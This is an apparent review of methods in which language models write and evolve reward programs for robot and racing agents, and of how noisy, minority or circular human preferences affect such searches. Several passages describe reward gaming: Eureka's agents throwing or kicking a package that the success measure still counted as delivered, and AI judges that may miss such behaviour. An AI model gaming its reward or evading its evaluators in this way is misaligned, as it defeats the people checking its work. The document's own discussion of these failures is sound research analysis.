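The language model receives a description of the task and a list of the variables that the simulator provides, and it returns code. A simple reward function for a simulated car might look like this:

```
def reward(speed, offset, crashed):
    pace   = 1.0 if 9.0 <= speed <= 10.5 else 0.0
    centre = exp(-offset)
    crash  = -10.0 if crashed else 0.0
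    return 0.5 * pace + 0.3 * centre + crash
```

Speed is in metres per second, and the offset is the distance in metres from the middle of the road. The first three lines of the body define the components, and the last line sets their weights.

A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains one agent on each program. Judges compare videos of the agents in pairs, and the system turns their answers into a score for each program. It sends the best programs back to the language model, with comments on how their agents behaved, and the model writes the next generation.

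An agent trained on the program above might learn to stand still in the middle of the road. That earns 0.3 per step with little risk of a crash, and speeding up brings no extra reward until the car reaches 9 m/s. If the judges comment that the car doesn't move, the language model can mutate the first component:

```
    pace = max(0, 1 - abs(speed - 9.75) / 9.75)
```

Increasing speed from 5 to 8 m/s now raises this component from 0.51 to 0.82. Gaussian noise can't be guided by a comment in this way. Crossover combines components from two parent programs, for instance by adding one parent's penalty for jerky steering to the other.

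### REvolve

Hazra and colleagues tested *REvolve* on three simulated tasks: driving through a neighbourhood, making a humanoid run, and opening a door with a five-fingered robot hand. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the programs. The researchers renamed the variables and didn't mention the simulator, to make it harder for the model to copy a known reward function from memory.

The search starts with 16 programs, which it distributes at random among 13 sub-populations. It produces each new program as follows.

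1. Choose mutation or crossover with equal probability.
2. Draw a sub-population, favouring those with a higher average rating.
3. Draw one parent from it for mutation or two for crossover, again favouring higher ratings.
4. Have GPT-4 modify one component of the single parent, or combine the best components of the two.
5. Train an agent on the result and have people judge it.
6. Add the program to the sub-population if its rating is at least the sub-population's average. Otherwise discard it.

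The sub-populations are meant to stop one early success from taking over the whole search, and programs occasionally migrate between them. But if 16 programs are distributed randomly among 13 sub-populations, on average 3.6 sub-populations are empty and 4.8 have a single program, so fewer than five contain the two parents that crossover needs. The printed algorithm has no rule for sub-populations with fewer than two programs. Four sub-populations of four would avoid most of this problem.

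The rule in step 6 helps preserve variety by letting in programs that are good but not the best. Hazra and colleagues add that it makes the average fitness of a sub-population rise steadily. This would be true if ratings were fixed, but the method also matches new agents against earlier ones and updates every agent's Elo rating at the end of each generation. The ratings are also imprecise because the 200 judgments per generation give each of the 16 new programs at most about 25 matches on average, so luck often decides whether a program gets in.

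Each judge watches two videos of 30 to 40 seconds, picks one or calls a tie, and ticks boxes for what the agents did well or badly. The system turns the ticks into sentences for GPT-4.

The main comparison was with Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023. Eureka also has a language model write a batch of reward programs, but it keeps only the best one and asks the model for improved versions. The original Eureka needs a hand-written measure of success to find the best program. Hazra and colleagues gave one version of Eureka the same kind of human ratings and comments as *REvolve* and trained the same number of agents for both, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of keeping a population. After seven generations, a new group of judges compared the best agents.

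| Source of the agent | Driving | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| *REvolve*, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| *REvolve*, automatic feedback | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automatic feedback | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Reward written by experts | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

By the Elo formula, judges should prefer *REvolve*'s agent to the agent from Eureka with human feedback about 61% of the time in driving, 54% for the humanoid and 60% for the hand. They should prefer it to the agent trained on the experts' reward about 74% of the time on every task. *REvolve* also beat its own automatic version by 46 to 72 Elo points, so human feedback seems to have helped about as much as the population did.

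The evidence that the population helps is fairly weak, because each search takes thousands of GPU-hours and Hazra and colleagues ran it only twice. The 29-point lead on the humanoid could easily be luck. Improvement levelled off by the fifth generation, so stopping there would have saved two sevenths of the computing and 400 judgments per search.

Hazra and colleagues also trained new driving agents on *REvolve*'s winning reward function in two unfamiliar environments. In the one with heavier traffic, these agents lasted 135 of 1,000 steps on average, compared with 99 for agents trained on Eureka's reward, while the human driver completed all 1,000. But *REvolve*'s agents got 0.68 on the hand-written driving score and the human got 0.75, so the score barely distinguishes a driver who finishes from one who fails early. This is a good reason to have people watch the driving.

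### Asking only for the best and the worst

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) uses far fewer human judgments than *REvolve*, 49 compared with about 1,400. In each round, its method, In-Context Preference Learning, has a language model write six reward programs and trains an agent on each. A person watches videos of the six agents and picks the best and the worst. Finding the best takes five comparisons and finding the worst of the rest takes four, so five rounds take 45. Choosing among the five winners takes another four.

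The language model is given the best and worst programs, the values of their components during training, and the changes from each round's winner to the next. Like Eureka, the method is a greedy search that builds on one winner per round, although earlier winners remain in the prompt.

In tests with simulated judges, Yu and colleagues compared this approach with methods that learn a neural reward model from scratch. On a task in which a four-legged robot must run, their method scored 12.0 with 49 comparisons, while the best of the other methods scored 6.0 with 49 and 8.5 with 15,000. They conclude that language models reduce human effort at least thirtyfold. But 30 programs written without any feedback reached 9.4 on this task, so the language model's prior knowledge accounts for most of the reduction, and the comparisons add a smaller improvement.

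Real volunteers added less than simulated judges did.

| Feedback | Four-legged robot | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 9.5 |
| Volunteers | 11.1 | 10.7 |
| Simulated judge | 12.0 | 13.2 |

Feedback from volunteers produced about two thirds of the improvement that the simulated judge's did on the first task, and a third on the second. It made almost no difference on two of the five tasks with volunteers. The simulated judge had an unfair advantage because it chose programs by the same score that Yu and colleagues used to evaluate the results.

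The strongest example of the method is making a humanoid jump like a person, a task without a score. Most agents lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. This movement didn't lead to better jumps in later rounds, although a measure of height would have rewarded it. In the first round, the volunteer instead chose an agent that never left the ground but seemed to be trying to jump with both legs. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping. Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred this jump to the best one from a search without feedback. They all compared the same two methods on one task, so the vote is weak evidence of how reliably the method works. The example does show that a person can recognise promise in a failed attempt that a score would have ranked last.

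Judges had to wait several hours between rounds while new agents trained. Yu and colleagues also found that the result depended on how varied the first programs were. They had to leave out a task in which a robot dog follows commands, because people couldn't tell from the video whether it had obeyed.

### An AI judge for racing agents

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, a Sony AI study from November 2025, replaces the human judges with a vision-language model. The goal was to match GT Sophy, a racing agent that beats top human players using a reward function that experts had refined over time. The language model's only instruction was to win races while following the rules and showing good sportsmanship.

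Each run had four rounds. In every round:

1. GPT-4o wrote ten reward programs.
2. A filter kept the five that best agreed with the stored comparisons, as measured by the alignment coefficient.
3. The team trained an agent on each of the five, for a fifth of the usual training time.
4. GPT-4.1 compared all ten pairs of agents, and a Bradley-Terry fit ranked them.
5. One of the researchers watched the winner and wrote comments for the next round.

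To compare two agents, GPT-4.1 received up to three minutes of each race, cut into 15-second clips, along with data from the game. It described the two agents' clips side by side. A language model then read all the descriptions and chose the better agent.

After four rounds, the team fully trained an agent on the winning program and raced it from last place against 19 of the game's own cars. An agent was valid if it spent no more time off the track or touching other cars than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. The team ran each version of the system ten times.

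| Version | Valid agents | Better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One program per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Full system, with AI comments instead of human ones | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The human comments clearly mattered. If they made no difference, a gap as large as ten valid agents to three would occur by chance about once in 650 times. The benefit of searching over several programs is less certain. The full system beat GT Sophy three times and the single-program version did so once. With four successes in total, a split at least this favorable to the full system would occur about 29% of the time even if the search had no effect.

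To check the AI judge, ten people who knew the game labelled pairs of agents from ten randomly chosen rounds. The AI judge agreed with them 74% of the time, and they agreed with each other 79% of the time. If every pair has a right answer and judges err independently, two people who are each right with probability q agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Under these assumptions, 79% agreement means that q is about 88%, and the AI judge is right about 82% of the time.

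The AI judge's agreement with people came mostly from the game data. Agreement was 71% with the data alone but only 63% with video alone, although people judged from video. Without such data, an AI judge like this one would have been much less useful for a real robot. GPT-4.1 is an older model, so the check is worth repeating with a newer one, and it requires only a few hundred human answers.

### A filter that lacked data

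A good filter would save a lot of computing, since even the shortened training takes about two days per agent. But the filter has no stored comparisons to use in the first round, 10 in the second, 20 in the third and 30 in the fourth. The last 10 of a run's 40 comparisons arrive after the final filtering.

To test how many comparisons the filter needs, the team pooled all 400 from the ten runs and drew random samples of different sizes. They calculated each program's alignment coefficient on the sample, then checked whether the better-aligned program of a pair had also produced the agent that the AI judge preferred. The coefficient predicted the judge's preference clearly better than chance only with about 100 comparisons or more. During the actual runs, the filter therefore probably did little better than choosing five programs at random, and the good results must have come from other parts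 of the system.

A new run may need even more than 100 comparisons, partly because its comparisons repeat much of the same information. Thirty comparisons in one run involve only 15 agents, and ranking the five agents in a round determines all ten of its answers. A random sample from the pool covers many more agents.

Second, the test gives the filter help that it wouldn't have in practice. Suppose programs A and B trained agents a and b, and the judge preferred a. Program A usually gives agent a the higher reward, because agent a learned to maximise the reward from A, and program B usually favours agent b. If the sample includes this comparison, A agrees with the judge and B doesn't, which pushes the prediction toward the right answer. A newly written program has no agent in the data, so it gets no such help. One could remove this effect by leaving out all comparisons that involve the two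 agents.

Until a run has a few hundred comparisons, training agents on the reward programs that differ most from each other would make more sense. Those agents would also provide more informative comparisons for later rounds.

### What changed in 2026

Systems from 2026 mostly try to get better results from a limited number of training runs. *EvoNav* solves the shortage of comparisons by ranking trajectories with a rule instead of a judge. It stores 1,000 robot trajectories through crowds, ten for each of 100 scenes, and the rule ranks success above progress and progress above collision. A program's score is how closely its ranking matches the rule's. Eight programs evolve this way for ten generations, each of which takes only minutes of ordinary computing. They then go through 16 rounds with small, briefly trained agents and three rounds with full training.

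Robots trained on a good hand-written reward reached their goal 89.4% of the time, and those trained on Eureka's reward did so 86.7% of the time. With *EvoNav*'s rewards, the rate was 90.1% after the first stage, 92.9% after the second and 93.2% after the third. Most of the improvement therefore came before any full training, although the last stage also reduced collisions from 5.9% to 4.5%. The first stage is much like the Gran Turismo filter with plenty of data, but its rule covers only what a programmer thought to write down.

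*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model three roles, each with its own prompt: writing unusual programs, cautiously improving the best program, and combining good programs. The search shifts from the first role to the other two over five rounds of 16 programs and keeps a pool of the five best programs found so far.

The reported average scores are 1.46 for Eureka, 1.85 for the automatic version of *REvolve* and 2.49 for the new method, on a scale where the benchmark's hand-written reward scores 1. *REvolve*'s scores on the six individual tasks actually average 1.97. Most of the differences between methods come from one task, opening a cabinet, where the hand-written reward does very badly. Without that task, the averages are 1.13 for Eureka, 1.19 for *REvolve* and 1.36 for the new method.

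*Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) found that Eureka's greedy search did better than *REvolve*'s population. Each method was allowed up to 128 programs on ten tasks for a pair of robot hands. Eureka had an average success rate of 79% and the automatic version of *REvolve* 66%, with Eureka ahead on seven of the ten tasks. The paper's own method reached 92%. It replaces a fixed rule for choosing parents with an AI agent that can look through every earlier program, score, training curve and error message, keep notes on what went wrong, and decide what to try next. An outside schedule determines when the agent refines the best program and when it starts afresh.

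Keeping a population of programs therefore doesn't reliably beat improving the best one, probably because weaker parents use up compute-heavy training runs. When Chang and colleagues enlarged their pool from 5 programs to 16 without testing more candidates, the score on a running task fell from 7.3 to 3.8, and success at handling a pen fell from 90% to 56%. A pool of three also did worse than a pool of five. With about a hundred tests in total, a handful of parents seems to be enough, especially if the language model can still read about the failures.

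*InterEvolve* (2026) instead divides the work between a language model and CMA-ES, the evolution strategy that the racing algorithm also used. The language model revises the structure of a program, meaning its components and the stages of the task. CMA-ES then tunes the numerical constants while the structure stays fixed. This seems sensible, since language models are good at thinking of relevant components but have to guess at the weights.

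None of these systems collects human judgments during the search. *EvoNav* uses its rule and navigation measures, Chang and colleagues and Li and colleagues use task scores, and *InterEvolve* uses a verifier with a list of criteria. These papers show how to search for reward programs efficiently when success is easy to measure, but they don't test how well the search works with human judgments.

*RDA* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) also uses a judge, but the judge is GPT-5. The model divides an instruction into subtasks, such as walking to a package, standing behind it and pushing it gently. It scores videos of each agent from 0 to 1 on every subtask and explains the scores. The program with the highest average score becomes the basis for the next round. Unlike a single preference between two videos, these explanations show the model which part of the reward to change.

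### How these searches go wrong

The candidate reward functions that a language model writes can be almost the same program with different weights. All 200 that the Gran Turismo team analysed had components for collisions, track limits and forward progress, and 91% had one for smooth driving. The other functions correlated almost perfectly with the best one once the team had adjusted their weights to match it.

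Weights can matter a great deal, however. Hazra and colleagues tried 17 sets of weights for the experts' four-component driving reward, and the scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.65. If a generation contains only variations on one program, tuning that program's weights numerically is probably a better use of computing than asking the language model for more programs.

A reward function can also agree with the stored comparisons and still train a bad agent. Suppose a program rewards a humanoid for getting a package close to a target, and all the stored videos show the humanoid pushing the package. If people preferred the pushes that got closer, the program agrees with every comparison. But an agent trained on it may find that throwing the package works better. Lee and colleagues saw Eureka's agents throw or kick the package to its destination, and the task's own measure of success counted these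 as deliveries.

The Gran Turismo team had a related problem when they adjusted the weights of two poor reward functions until both correlated almost perfectly with the best one. Retraining improved one agent, while the other finished higher in races but collided with more cars. A small disagreement between reward functions on old data can become important once an agent starts to exploit it, so someone should watch the final agent before using it.

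An AI judge may not be enough for that last check. Lee and colleagues found that their agents followed instructions better than Eureka's, but GPT-4.1 did the grading, and the judge that guided the search was a model from the same company. Errors that both models make would not show up in the grades. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their agent, which reads only text, can fail to notice when a policy gets a high score by moving unnaturally.

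Human judges, by contrast, notice odd behaviour but get tired. In *REvolve*, each judge's 20 pairs of videos take 20 to 27 minutes to watch, and the choice probably gets harder in later generations as the agents become more alike. None of these studies measured whether the answers became less reliable. One could test this by showing each judge a few of the first pairs again at the end of the session and counting how many answers change. To reduce the work, an AI judge could compare every pair twice, with the videos in opposite orders, and people could judge the pairs where its answer changes. People should also judge a random sample of the other pairs, since an AI judge can be consistently wrong.

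## When answers are wrong, random or circular

People's answers can be inconsistent in three ways. Someone may give a wrong answer to a question they could have answered correctly, perhaps because they clicked on the wrong video. If two items look almost the same, the answer may be little better than random. Answers can also form a cycle, in which someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Averaging more answers reduces the effect of mistakes and random choices, but it can't remove a genuine cycle.

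### How many answers are wrong

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) puts the share of wrong answers in language-model preference data at 20–40%. Robots seem at least as hard to judge. In *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), five students with no background in robotics judged a simulated robot learning backflips, and nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with a reward function written by experts. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports 55% and 60% for two sets of human comparisons of a robot hand.

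Pure guessing would produce only 50% disagreement, so carelessness can't explain the 60%. The people were probably judging something the reward function doesn't measure. All these figures count disagreements with a reference, which can also be wrong.

### What a slip does to lexicase selection

Suppose a fraction e of the stored answers are wrong. A candidate that ranks every pair correctly then fails exactly the comparisons with wrong answers. If at least one rival in the pool passes any given one of those comparisons, the correct candidate survives k filtering steps with probability (1 − e)^k.

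| Wrong answers | Survives 5 steps | Survives 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% |
| 40% | 8% | 0.6% |

In the earlier example with 1,000 candidates, a selection event took about ten steps. At an error rate of 10%, a perfect candidate therefore drops out of about two thirds of the events.

Wrong answers affect a total score far less. Suppose a rival misranks ten pairs that the correct candidate gets right, and the two agree on everything else. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the rival gets the higher total only when at least six of those ten answers are wrong, which happens about once in 6,800 times. In a lexicase event between the two, whichever of the ten comparisons comes first decides the winner, so the rival wins 10% of the time on average. With 100 such pairs, the rival is even less likely to get the higher total, but it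 still wins 10% of the lexicase events.

Methods that fit one model to all the answers benefit from averaging in the same way. In a test in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) with 300,000 comparisons, 33.6% of them wrong, the results followed the same trend as without errors, only a little less closely. Gao and colleagues trained a language model with DPO on answers from a simulated judge. Raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the model's win rate against its starting version by less than ten points when the error rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Even with 45% errors, the trained model won more than half the time.

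When wrong answers are stored, a lexicase search uses the same ones in every generation. Mutation may eventually produce a candidate that agrees with every answer the correct candidate agrees with, plus one of the wrong ones. The new candidate then dominates the correct one, which no longer has any chance of being selected.

### When the skip rule helps

The formula above describes the worst case. A wrong answer to a comparison does no harm if every candidate left in the pool fails it, because lexicase selection then skips the comparison.

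In the driving example from the background section, only candidates with a braking weight below −2/3 pass the person's first comparison. Suppose the person also compares two 8 km trips and mistakenly clicks on the one with more hard brakings. Only candidates with a positive braking weight pass that comparison. No candidate passes both, so whichever comparison comes first determines which candidates remain, and the skip rule drops the other.

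With one correct comparison of this kind, the slip therefore does damage in half the events. With nine, it must come before all nine, which happens in one event out of ten. Overlapping questions thus protect a lexicase search against gross mistakes, even though they look wasteful when answers are reliable. They help less with a mistake on a close pair, because plausible rivals may agree with the mistaken answer and few other comparisons remove them. However, the damage is often smaller, since such a rival may be only slightly wrong.

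### Grouping comparisons into batches

Another remedy is to filter candidates by groups of comparisons. Aenugu and Spector (2019) introduced batch-lexicase selection for programs that evolve classification rules in *Lexicase Selection in Learning Classifier Systems*. A candidate stays in the pool if its accuracy on the batch exceeds a threshold. They recommend a threshold of 90% and batches of 5–10% of the data. Their pseudocode doesn't skip batches that every candidate fails, so a programmer has to add that rule.

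A 90% threshold is too strict for small batches. If 10% of answers are wrong, a correct candidate passes fewer than nine out of ten comparisons 26% of the time. With a threshold of seven out of ten, it survives a batch 98.7% of the time, while a candidate that ranks pairs at random survives 17% of the time. Four batches then reduce 1,000 random candidates to about one, and the correct candidate survives all four 95% of the time, compared with 35% when filtering by single comparisons. Four batches use 40 comparisons instead of ten, but stored comparisons can be reused in every event.

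The experimental support is weaker than this calculation suggests. Aenugu and Spector tested digit recognition from a seven-part display in which each part was wrong 10% of the time. Plain lexicase selection did worst, batches did reasonably well, and selection in proportion to total score did best. But the noise was in the inputs rather than the answers, and Aenugu and Spector attribute the poor result to most rules covering fewer than five examples. *A Performance Analysis of Lexicase-Based and Traditional Selection Methods in GP* (2024) describes a later version of the batch method, for numerical problems, that draws new batches in every generation. That seems sensible here too, since a wrong answer then doesn't always affect the same batch.

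Batches can also eliminate a minority's candidates. Suppose one group gives 80% of the answers and another gives 20%. Each group has a specialist that passes all of its own group's comparisons and a random half of the other's. In plain lexicase selection between the two, the minority's specialist wins 20% of selection events. With random batches of ten and a threshold of seven, it wins 1.6%.

If the data records who gave each answer, a program can fill each batch with answers from one person. The minority's specialist then wins about 20% again, and a person's occasional mistakes still average out within the batch. This requires about ten answers from each person, but nobody has to know which group each person belongs to.

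### Discarding suspect answers

Cheng and colleagues try to find the wrong answers while a single reward model is training. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so an answer is suspect if a partly trained model gives it a low probability. Their method, RIME, measures this as −ln P(recorded answer), which is 0.1 for an answer with a probability of 90% and 2.3 for one with 10%. The model trains only on answers below the limit

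−ln ρ + αρ + βs

where ρ is the largest loss among the answers that it trusted in the last update, α is 0.5, and s is the standard deviation of the measure. The factor β, which has nothing to do with the β of the Bradley-Terry model, falls from 3 to 1 during training and makes the filter stricter. RIME ignores answers above the limit, but reverses any with a value above 6.9, which means that the model gives them a probability below one in 1,000.

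Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with PEBBLE, the method they built it on, at error rates from 10% to 30%. Averaged over these rates, RIME scored 838 on a simulated walking task and PEBBLE scored 692. A robot arm succeeded in pressing a button in 86% of trials with RIME and 50% with PEBBLE. The two methods were equal on a running task. RIME also learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 of the students' answers. It still needs more answers when more of them are wrong. With 30% errors, it scored 493 on the walking task with 500 answers and 741 with 1,000.

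The method relies on errors being surprising. If the model scores two segments almost equally, either answer has a probability of about 50%, so a wrong one doesn't stand out. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) put the errors on exactly those pairs. With 30% errors, RIME scored 182 on a running task, compared with 473 when they spread the errors evenly. On a walking task, however, errors on close pairs did less harm than evenly spread ones. Each result averages only five runs, and the runs varied widely.

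Li, Kethireddy and Das also compare RIME with three methods that had no filter. RIME came first in 6% of the comparisons on the running task, 37% on the walking task and 44% on a task with a four-legged robot. If all four methods were equally good, each would come first 25% of the time, so only the running result counts against RIME.

An alternative is to make the reward less sensitive to individual answers. In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) use a network to summarise what the preferred examples have in common, and reward behaviour for resembling that summary. This gave more stable results under label noise than the methods they compared it with. But a single summary, like a single reward model, can't represent a minority's preferences separately.

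### An error or a minority view?

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users sincerely want short answers and the rest want long ones. A model fitted to everyone gives the minority's choices a probability of about 5%, or 3.0 on RIME's measure. If the filter ignores those choices, the remaining ones all favour long answers, and the model becomes more confident. The probability it gives the minority's choices may then fall below one in 1,000, and RIME would reverse them, recording a preference for short answers as a preference for long ones.

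The central difficulty in using a population on unreliable data is that a mistake and a minority's sincere choice can look exactly the same if each pair has one answer and nobody recorded who gave it. Lexicase selection picks candidates that pass unusual comparisons, so it also picks candidates that fit mistakes. Averages, random batches and filters reduce the influence of mistakes, but they also reduce the influence of minorities.

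Sincere disagreement seems to be common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of chatbot responses. The researchers found opposing preferences in 39% of about 10,000 pairs in one dataset and 24% of about 12,000 in the other. After reading a sample of the disagreements, they concluded that taste or vague prompts influenced more than 75% of them. Differences in preferred length contributed to about 40%.

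The true share may be lower, because they inferred the reasons from the responses instead of asking the people who had judged them. An accidental click on the shorter response looks like a preference for brevity. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that major public preference datasets contain either one person's answer to each pair or one merged answer, so they lack much of the information needed to tell accidents from real preferences.

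Asking the same person again can help distinguish errors from differences of opinion. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each label and explanation made sense, including their own. In one case, all four rejected a label, including the person who had given it, which is good evidence of an error. If that person had still defended it against the other three, a difference of opinion would have been more likely. The two rounds took each person about 41 hours, or five minutes per item, so this method is practical only for a sample.

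Asking a person the same question several times and taking the majority answer works well when errors are rare, as calculated in the section on total scores, but helps little when they are frequent. At an error rate of 40%, the majority of three answers is wrong 35% of the time.

Before collecting data, it helps to decide which kind of inconsistency matters more. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends placing a task on a scale from tasks with a true answer to tasks whose answers depend on people's beliefs and experience. Averaging the answers is reasonable for a question such as which robot walked further, but for a question about tone or politics, it seems safer to record who answered and accept that some candidate reward functions will fit mistaken answers.

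### Making pairs easier to tell apart

Wrong answers about close pairs often do limited harm, because the two items deserve similar rewards anyway. Li, Kethireddy and Das used a small vision-language model as a judge for balancing a pole on a cart, and it was wrong about 46% of the time. The agent still scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was spread randomly across pairs, because most of the judge's mistakes were about nearly identical images. But answers about close pairs do little to improve the reward model, so collecting them is wasteful when people can give only 100 answers.

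In *PB²* (2025, revised 2026), Driss, Davey and Akrour use a population of three agents to produce more varied behaviour, so that people get pairs that are easier to judge. The agents share one learned reward model, an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to all the answers. The method does not use lexicase selection or filter reward functions.

One agent, the anchor, simply maximises the learned reward. The other two also receive a bonus for behaving differently. A separate network, the discriminator, looks at a state and estimates which agent visited it. If q is the probability that it gives to the correct agent, the total reward at that step is

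learned reward + λ × ln q

Before the program rescales it, the bonus is zero if the discriminator identifies the agent with certainty and −1.1 if it assigns equal probability to three agents. Driss and colleagues used λ = 0.25 for walking and running tasks and 0.5 for navigation.

An agent gets the bonus only while its learned return is at least 90% of the anchor's, so that it doesn't become different by doing the task badly. After each round of questions, the other two agents copy the anchor's networks, and the bonus stops for about 5,000 steps while all three adapt to the new reward. If the anchor's return is negative, 90% of it is higher than the return itself, so the condition becomes stricter than intended.

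The experiments used a simulated teacher instead of people. It preferred the segment with the higher true return, but answered at random if the difference was less than a fraction ε of the higher return. With ε = 0.1, the teacher would choose at random between returns of 40 and 37, but would always prefer 40 to 35.

With perfect answers, *PB²* did about as well as QPA, which Driss and colleagues consider the best single-agent method. With ε = 0.1, *PB²* averaged about 750 over ten runs on a walking task after 100 comparisons, while QPA averaged about 400 and PEBBLE about 350. *PB²* also had a clear advantage with the four-legged robot.

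A second set of experiments tested how well the methods did with very few comparisons. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Comparisons | PB² | QPA | Best of the four other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open area | 4 | −211 | −406 | −321 |
| Open area | 6 | −141 | −285 | −156 |
| Open area | 8 | −179 | −235 | −196 |
| Open area | 10 | −127 | −112 | −112 |
| Maze | 8 | 19 | 31 | 36 |
| Maze | 12 | 85 | 64 | 81 |
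| Maze | 16 | 132 | 116 | 118 |
| Maze | 20 | 146 | 111 | 111 |

PB² lost to two other methods with ten comparisons in the open area, and came last of the five methods with eight comparisons in the maze. Several of its leads are too small to mean much with only five runs. With 12 comparisons in the maze, it led by four points, with standard deviations of 45 and 63. Its lead with 20 comparisons is more convincing. In one maze example, QPA's agent kept returning to a mediocre area, while one of PB²'s three agents found the way to the goal. Once the teacher had compared that route with the others, the shared reward led all three agents along it.

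Driss and colleagues also tested whether several reward models would produce variety without the bonus. They kept the population and gave each agent its own reward network, trained on the same answers. On the walking and running tasks, this ensemble performed much like QPA. The networks had learned nearly the same reward, so the agents behaved alike. Training several models on all the data therefore doesn't replace a method that keeps candidates different.

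The simulated teacher suits this method because it makes mistakes only on close pairs, whereas a person might also click on the wrong video, which more varied behaviour would not prevent. The teacher judges closeness by true returns, not by how similar the segments look. If the learned reward were accurate, agents with at least 90% of the anchor's return would often have similar true returns too, and the teacher would often answer at random. The advantage therefore probably comes from periods when the learned reward is wrong and agents with equal scores are in fact very different. A test with people would show whether they find the pairs easier to judge.

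### Cycles

A cycle may result from mistaken answers. Suppose X is clearly better than Y, and Y is clearly better than Z. If people answer each of the three pairs wrongly 10% of the time, their answers form a cycle 9% of the time. If they guess, their answers form a cycle 25% of the time. So it makes sense to repeat the three questions before treating a cycle as real.

Real cycles can arise even when someone judges every run by a consistent score, if the policies' scores vary from run to run. Here is an example with three policies.

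| Policy | Score of a run | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | always 3 | 3.0 |
| Y | 5 in 40% of runs, 2 in the rest | 3.2 |
| Z | 4 in 60% of runs, 1 in the rest | 2.8 |

Policy X beats Y in 60% of comparisons, Y beats Z in 64%, and Z beats X in 60%. If a program records only which policy wins more often, a reward function can match at most two of the three results, because it gives each policy a single average total. If X's total is higher than Y's, and Y's is higher than Z's, then X's must also be higher than Z's, which contradicts the third result. A reward function could still rank every individual run correctly, as the scores in the table do, so keeping the comparisons of individual runs avoids this kind of cycle.

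Even consistent answers don't determine a ranking if they are circular. Suppose one person consistently prefers recording x to y, y to z and z to x. Lexicase selection on these three comparisons would give a third of the places to each of the orders xyz, yzx and zxy. A Bradley-Terry fit would give all three recordings the same score.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues, whose racing method compares policies directly, borrow two ideas from voting theory. A Condorcet winner is a policy that beats every other policy in more than half of their comparisons, and the example has none. The Smith set is the smallest group of policies in which every member beats every policy outside the group. If a fourth policy, W, loses to X, Y and Z, the Smith set is X, Y and Z. When there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the Smith set.

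The race ranks policies by how many others they beat, which always puts members of the Smith set above the rest. Under the conditions of its guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, it therefore keeps the whole Smith set if there are enough places, and only members of the set if there are not. In the example, a race with one place could return X, Y or Z, even though each loses to one of the other two.

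Busa-Fekete and colleagues also prove that, under some continuity conditions, there is always a randomised policy that no other policy beats. It picks an ordinary policy at random before each run and follows that policy to the end. If X, Y and Z are the only ordinary policies, it picks X 41% of the time and Y and Z 29% each. It wins half of its comparisons against any of them, counting a tie as half a win.

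Neither idea accounts for how much better one run is than another. Z beats X more often than not, but its average is lower, and 40% of its runs get the lowest score in the table. For a robot that works near people, the steady policy is probably the better choice. A Smith set helps narrow down the candidates, but someone should look at their worst runs before choosing among them.

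## When groups of people want different things

A robot that hands people objects should offer them on the right to most people and on the left to those who are left-handed. If the recorded comparisons don't include handedness, some answers favour the right and others the left for no visible reason, and handedness is hidden context. *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, also applies the term to one person's answers, for example when they judged some pairs for speed and others for safety and nobody recorded which.

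A population can hold a specialist for each group, with one candidate that scores the right side higher and another that scores the left side higher. Lexicase selection can keep both without data on who is left-handed, because when a left-handed person's answer comes first, the skip rule drops right-handed people's answers.

This works well only if the candidates are simple enough. Suppose they can learn separately which side to use for cups and for scissors, and 10% of the answers about each object come from left-handed people. The first answer about each object decides the side for that object. Candidates that use the left for both then win only 1% of the selection events. Candidates that hand over cups on one side and scissors on the other win another 18%, although they suit neither group. This happens because the program filters by single comparisons and doesn't use information about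 which answers came from the same person. Restricting the candidates to a few features reduces the problem. If the data records who answered, filtering by batches of answers from one person also reduces it.

### How large a minority must be

Suppose there are only two kinds of specialist, and they disagree on every contested comparison. The first contested comparison then decides each selection event, so a group's specialist wins a share q of events, where q is the group's share of the contested comparisons. With S selection events in a generation, the specialist disappears with probability (1 − q)^S. For 100 events, that is about 1 in 38,000 when q is 10%, but 37% when q is 1%.

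A specialist also has to survive every later generation. Shahbandegan and Dolson (2024), in *On the Robustness of Lexicase Selection to Contradictory Objectives*, use this formula for surviving G generations:

P(survival) = (1 − (1 − q)^S)^G

| Share of contested comparisons | Lost in one generation of 100 events | Survives 100 generations of 100 events | Survives 100 generations of 1,000 events |
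|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 99.7% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 55% | almost 100% |
| 2% | 13% | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 37% | almost 0% | 99.6% |
| 0.5% | 61% | almost 0% | 51% |

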